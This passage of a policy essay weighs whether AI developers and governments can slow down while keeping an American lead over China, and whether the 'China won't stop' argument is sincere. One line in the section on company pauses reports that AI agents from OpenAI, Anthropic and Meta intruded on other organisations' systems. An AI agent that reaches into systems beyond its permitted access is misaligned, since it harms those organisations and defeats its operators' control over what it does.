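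Amodei wants to slow down and keep the American lead, and whether he can do both depends on the size of that lead. Bessent put it at three to six months in April, according to the Miami Herald, while Trump put it at about a year in the CBS interview in November. If American companies worked at half their usual speed and Chinese companies carried on as before, China would need twice the length of the lead to catch up. That would be six months to a year on Bessent's estimate, or about two years on Trump's, which would be late 2028. The lead would shrink throughout, which matters to anyone who thinks each month of it is valuable.

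If the United States slowed its AI development, Chinese companies might slow down too. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, which would slow them to some extent whether they wanted it or not. American officials who say that China will race ahead regardless are therefore contradicting their own government's claim that China depends partly on American work.

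OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. The pauses were short and partial, and they followed incidents. Hendrix notes that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems in the preceding months. The pauses show that a company can stop alone, but that was already plausible for stops this small. They resemble an airline grounding some of its planes after an accident to protect its passengers and itself, while intending to catch up later. Only a pause long enough for an AI company to lose its lead would show whether it would let a competitor overtake it for the sake of safety. Ideally, that pause would also begin before anything had gone wrong.

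Warnings from executives are even less binding. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. According to VOA, he urged researchers to leave the "default path". He may well mean it, but the essay doesn't commit Meta to anything.

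### Is the argument about China sincere?

The claim that "the other side will not stop" may be an honest judgement about security, but it is also convenient for anyone who dislikes limits for other reasons. They can use it to blame a foreign rival and make advocates of restraint look naive, and nobody can disprove it without making the rival a serious offer.

The American record gives some support to the first reading. The November chip rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule may reduce American chipmakers' sales, and China has threatened countermeasures. A government that mentioned China only to please technology companies would have had little reason to adopt the rule days before a summit.

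But the administration hasn't acted consistently on the belief that losing the race would be a disaster. It lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, under licence. Trump has suggested that sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He put off tougher limits before his trip, saying he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule themselves. Officials who defend the H200 sales could reply that the sales keep China dependent on older American products, but Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s.

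Trump's own explanations are better evidence against treating China as his decisive reason. He has said that the fear of AI is a hoax and that some rules would destroy trillions of dollars in value, and his administration objects to global governance in itself. All three objections would remain if China stopped tomorrow. Lautier recalls that Trump also acted against limits at home, signing an order in December 2025 that sent the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lautier concludes that the president accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet. That is a little harsh, because in the same order Trump asked for a single federal law to replace the state ones.

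Trump most likely does want to beat China, rather than using it as a pretext, and also thinks the danger is small. If so, he would build advanced AI regardless of what China did, like the sceptical government in the two-country game. To persuade him to stop, an advocate would have to convince him that the danger is greater, which better inspections in China would not do.

Chinese officials who say that Americans use safety as a cover for holding China back can point to Amodei's support for chip restrictions and Bessent's insistence on staying ahead. The complaint is reasonable, but it also lets them avoid saying what limits they would accept if the United States lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's motives are mixed as well. It would gain commercially if chip controls weakened its Chinese competitors, but having outside evaluators in its offices would mostly be a burden.

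Some kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings, and they apply to any government or company that uses the argument.

| Evidence | If fear of the rival is the real reason | If the argument is mainly convenient | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an offer of equal, inspected limits | Bargains over the inspections | Finds a new objection | The US-China agreements don't cover development |
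| Safety rules that wouldn't slow anyone down much | Accepts them | Opposes them too | Trump says he is open to guardrails but hasn't specified any |
| A growing lead over the rival | Becomes more willing to be careful | Reaches the same conclusion at any distance | Trump softened his tone in November while claiming a year's lead |
| Costly measures against the rival | Takes them even when its own companies lose sales | Takes only the cheap ones | Mixed: new chip rules, but continued H200 sales |

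Trump's softer tone in November is hard to interpret because his party had just lost the midterm elections and he was offering to work with Democrats on safeguards. Internal records would be more reliable evidence of his motives than public statements. If intelligence agencies had told him that China would probably match an American slowdown, and he kept saying it wouldn't, that would strongly suggest he made the claim because it was convenient. An assessment that China would cheat, written before the public argument began, would suggest he was sincere. Historians may eventually see such records, but not in time to inform voters.

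Until then, the simplest test is to ask officials on what terms they would slow down. If they can't name any, they aren't setting a condition. Xi is expected at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to have an AI safety pact ready for the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham will probably begin with private talks rather than an announcement in Miami, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He would need both Washington and Beijing to approve the pact, so his negotiators will have to ask each what it would accept.
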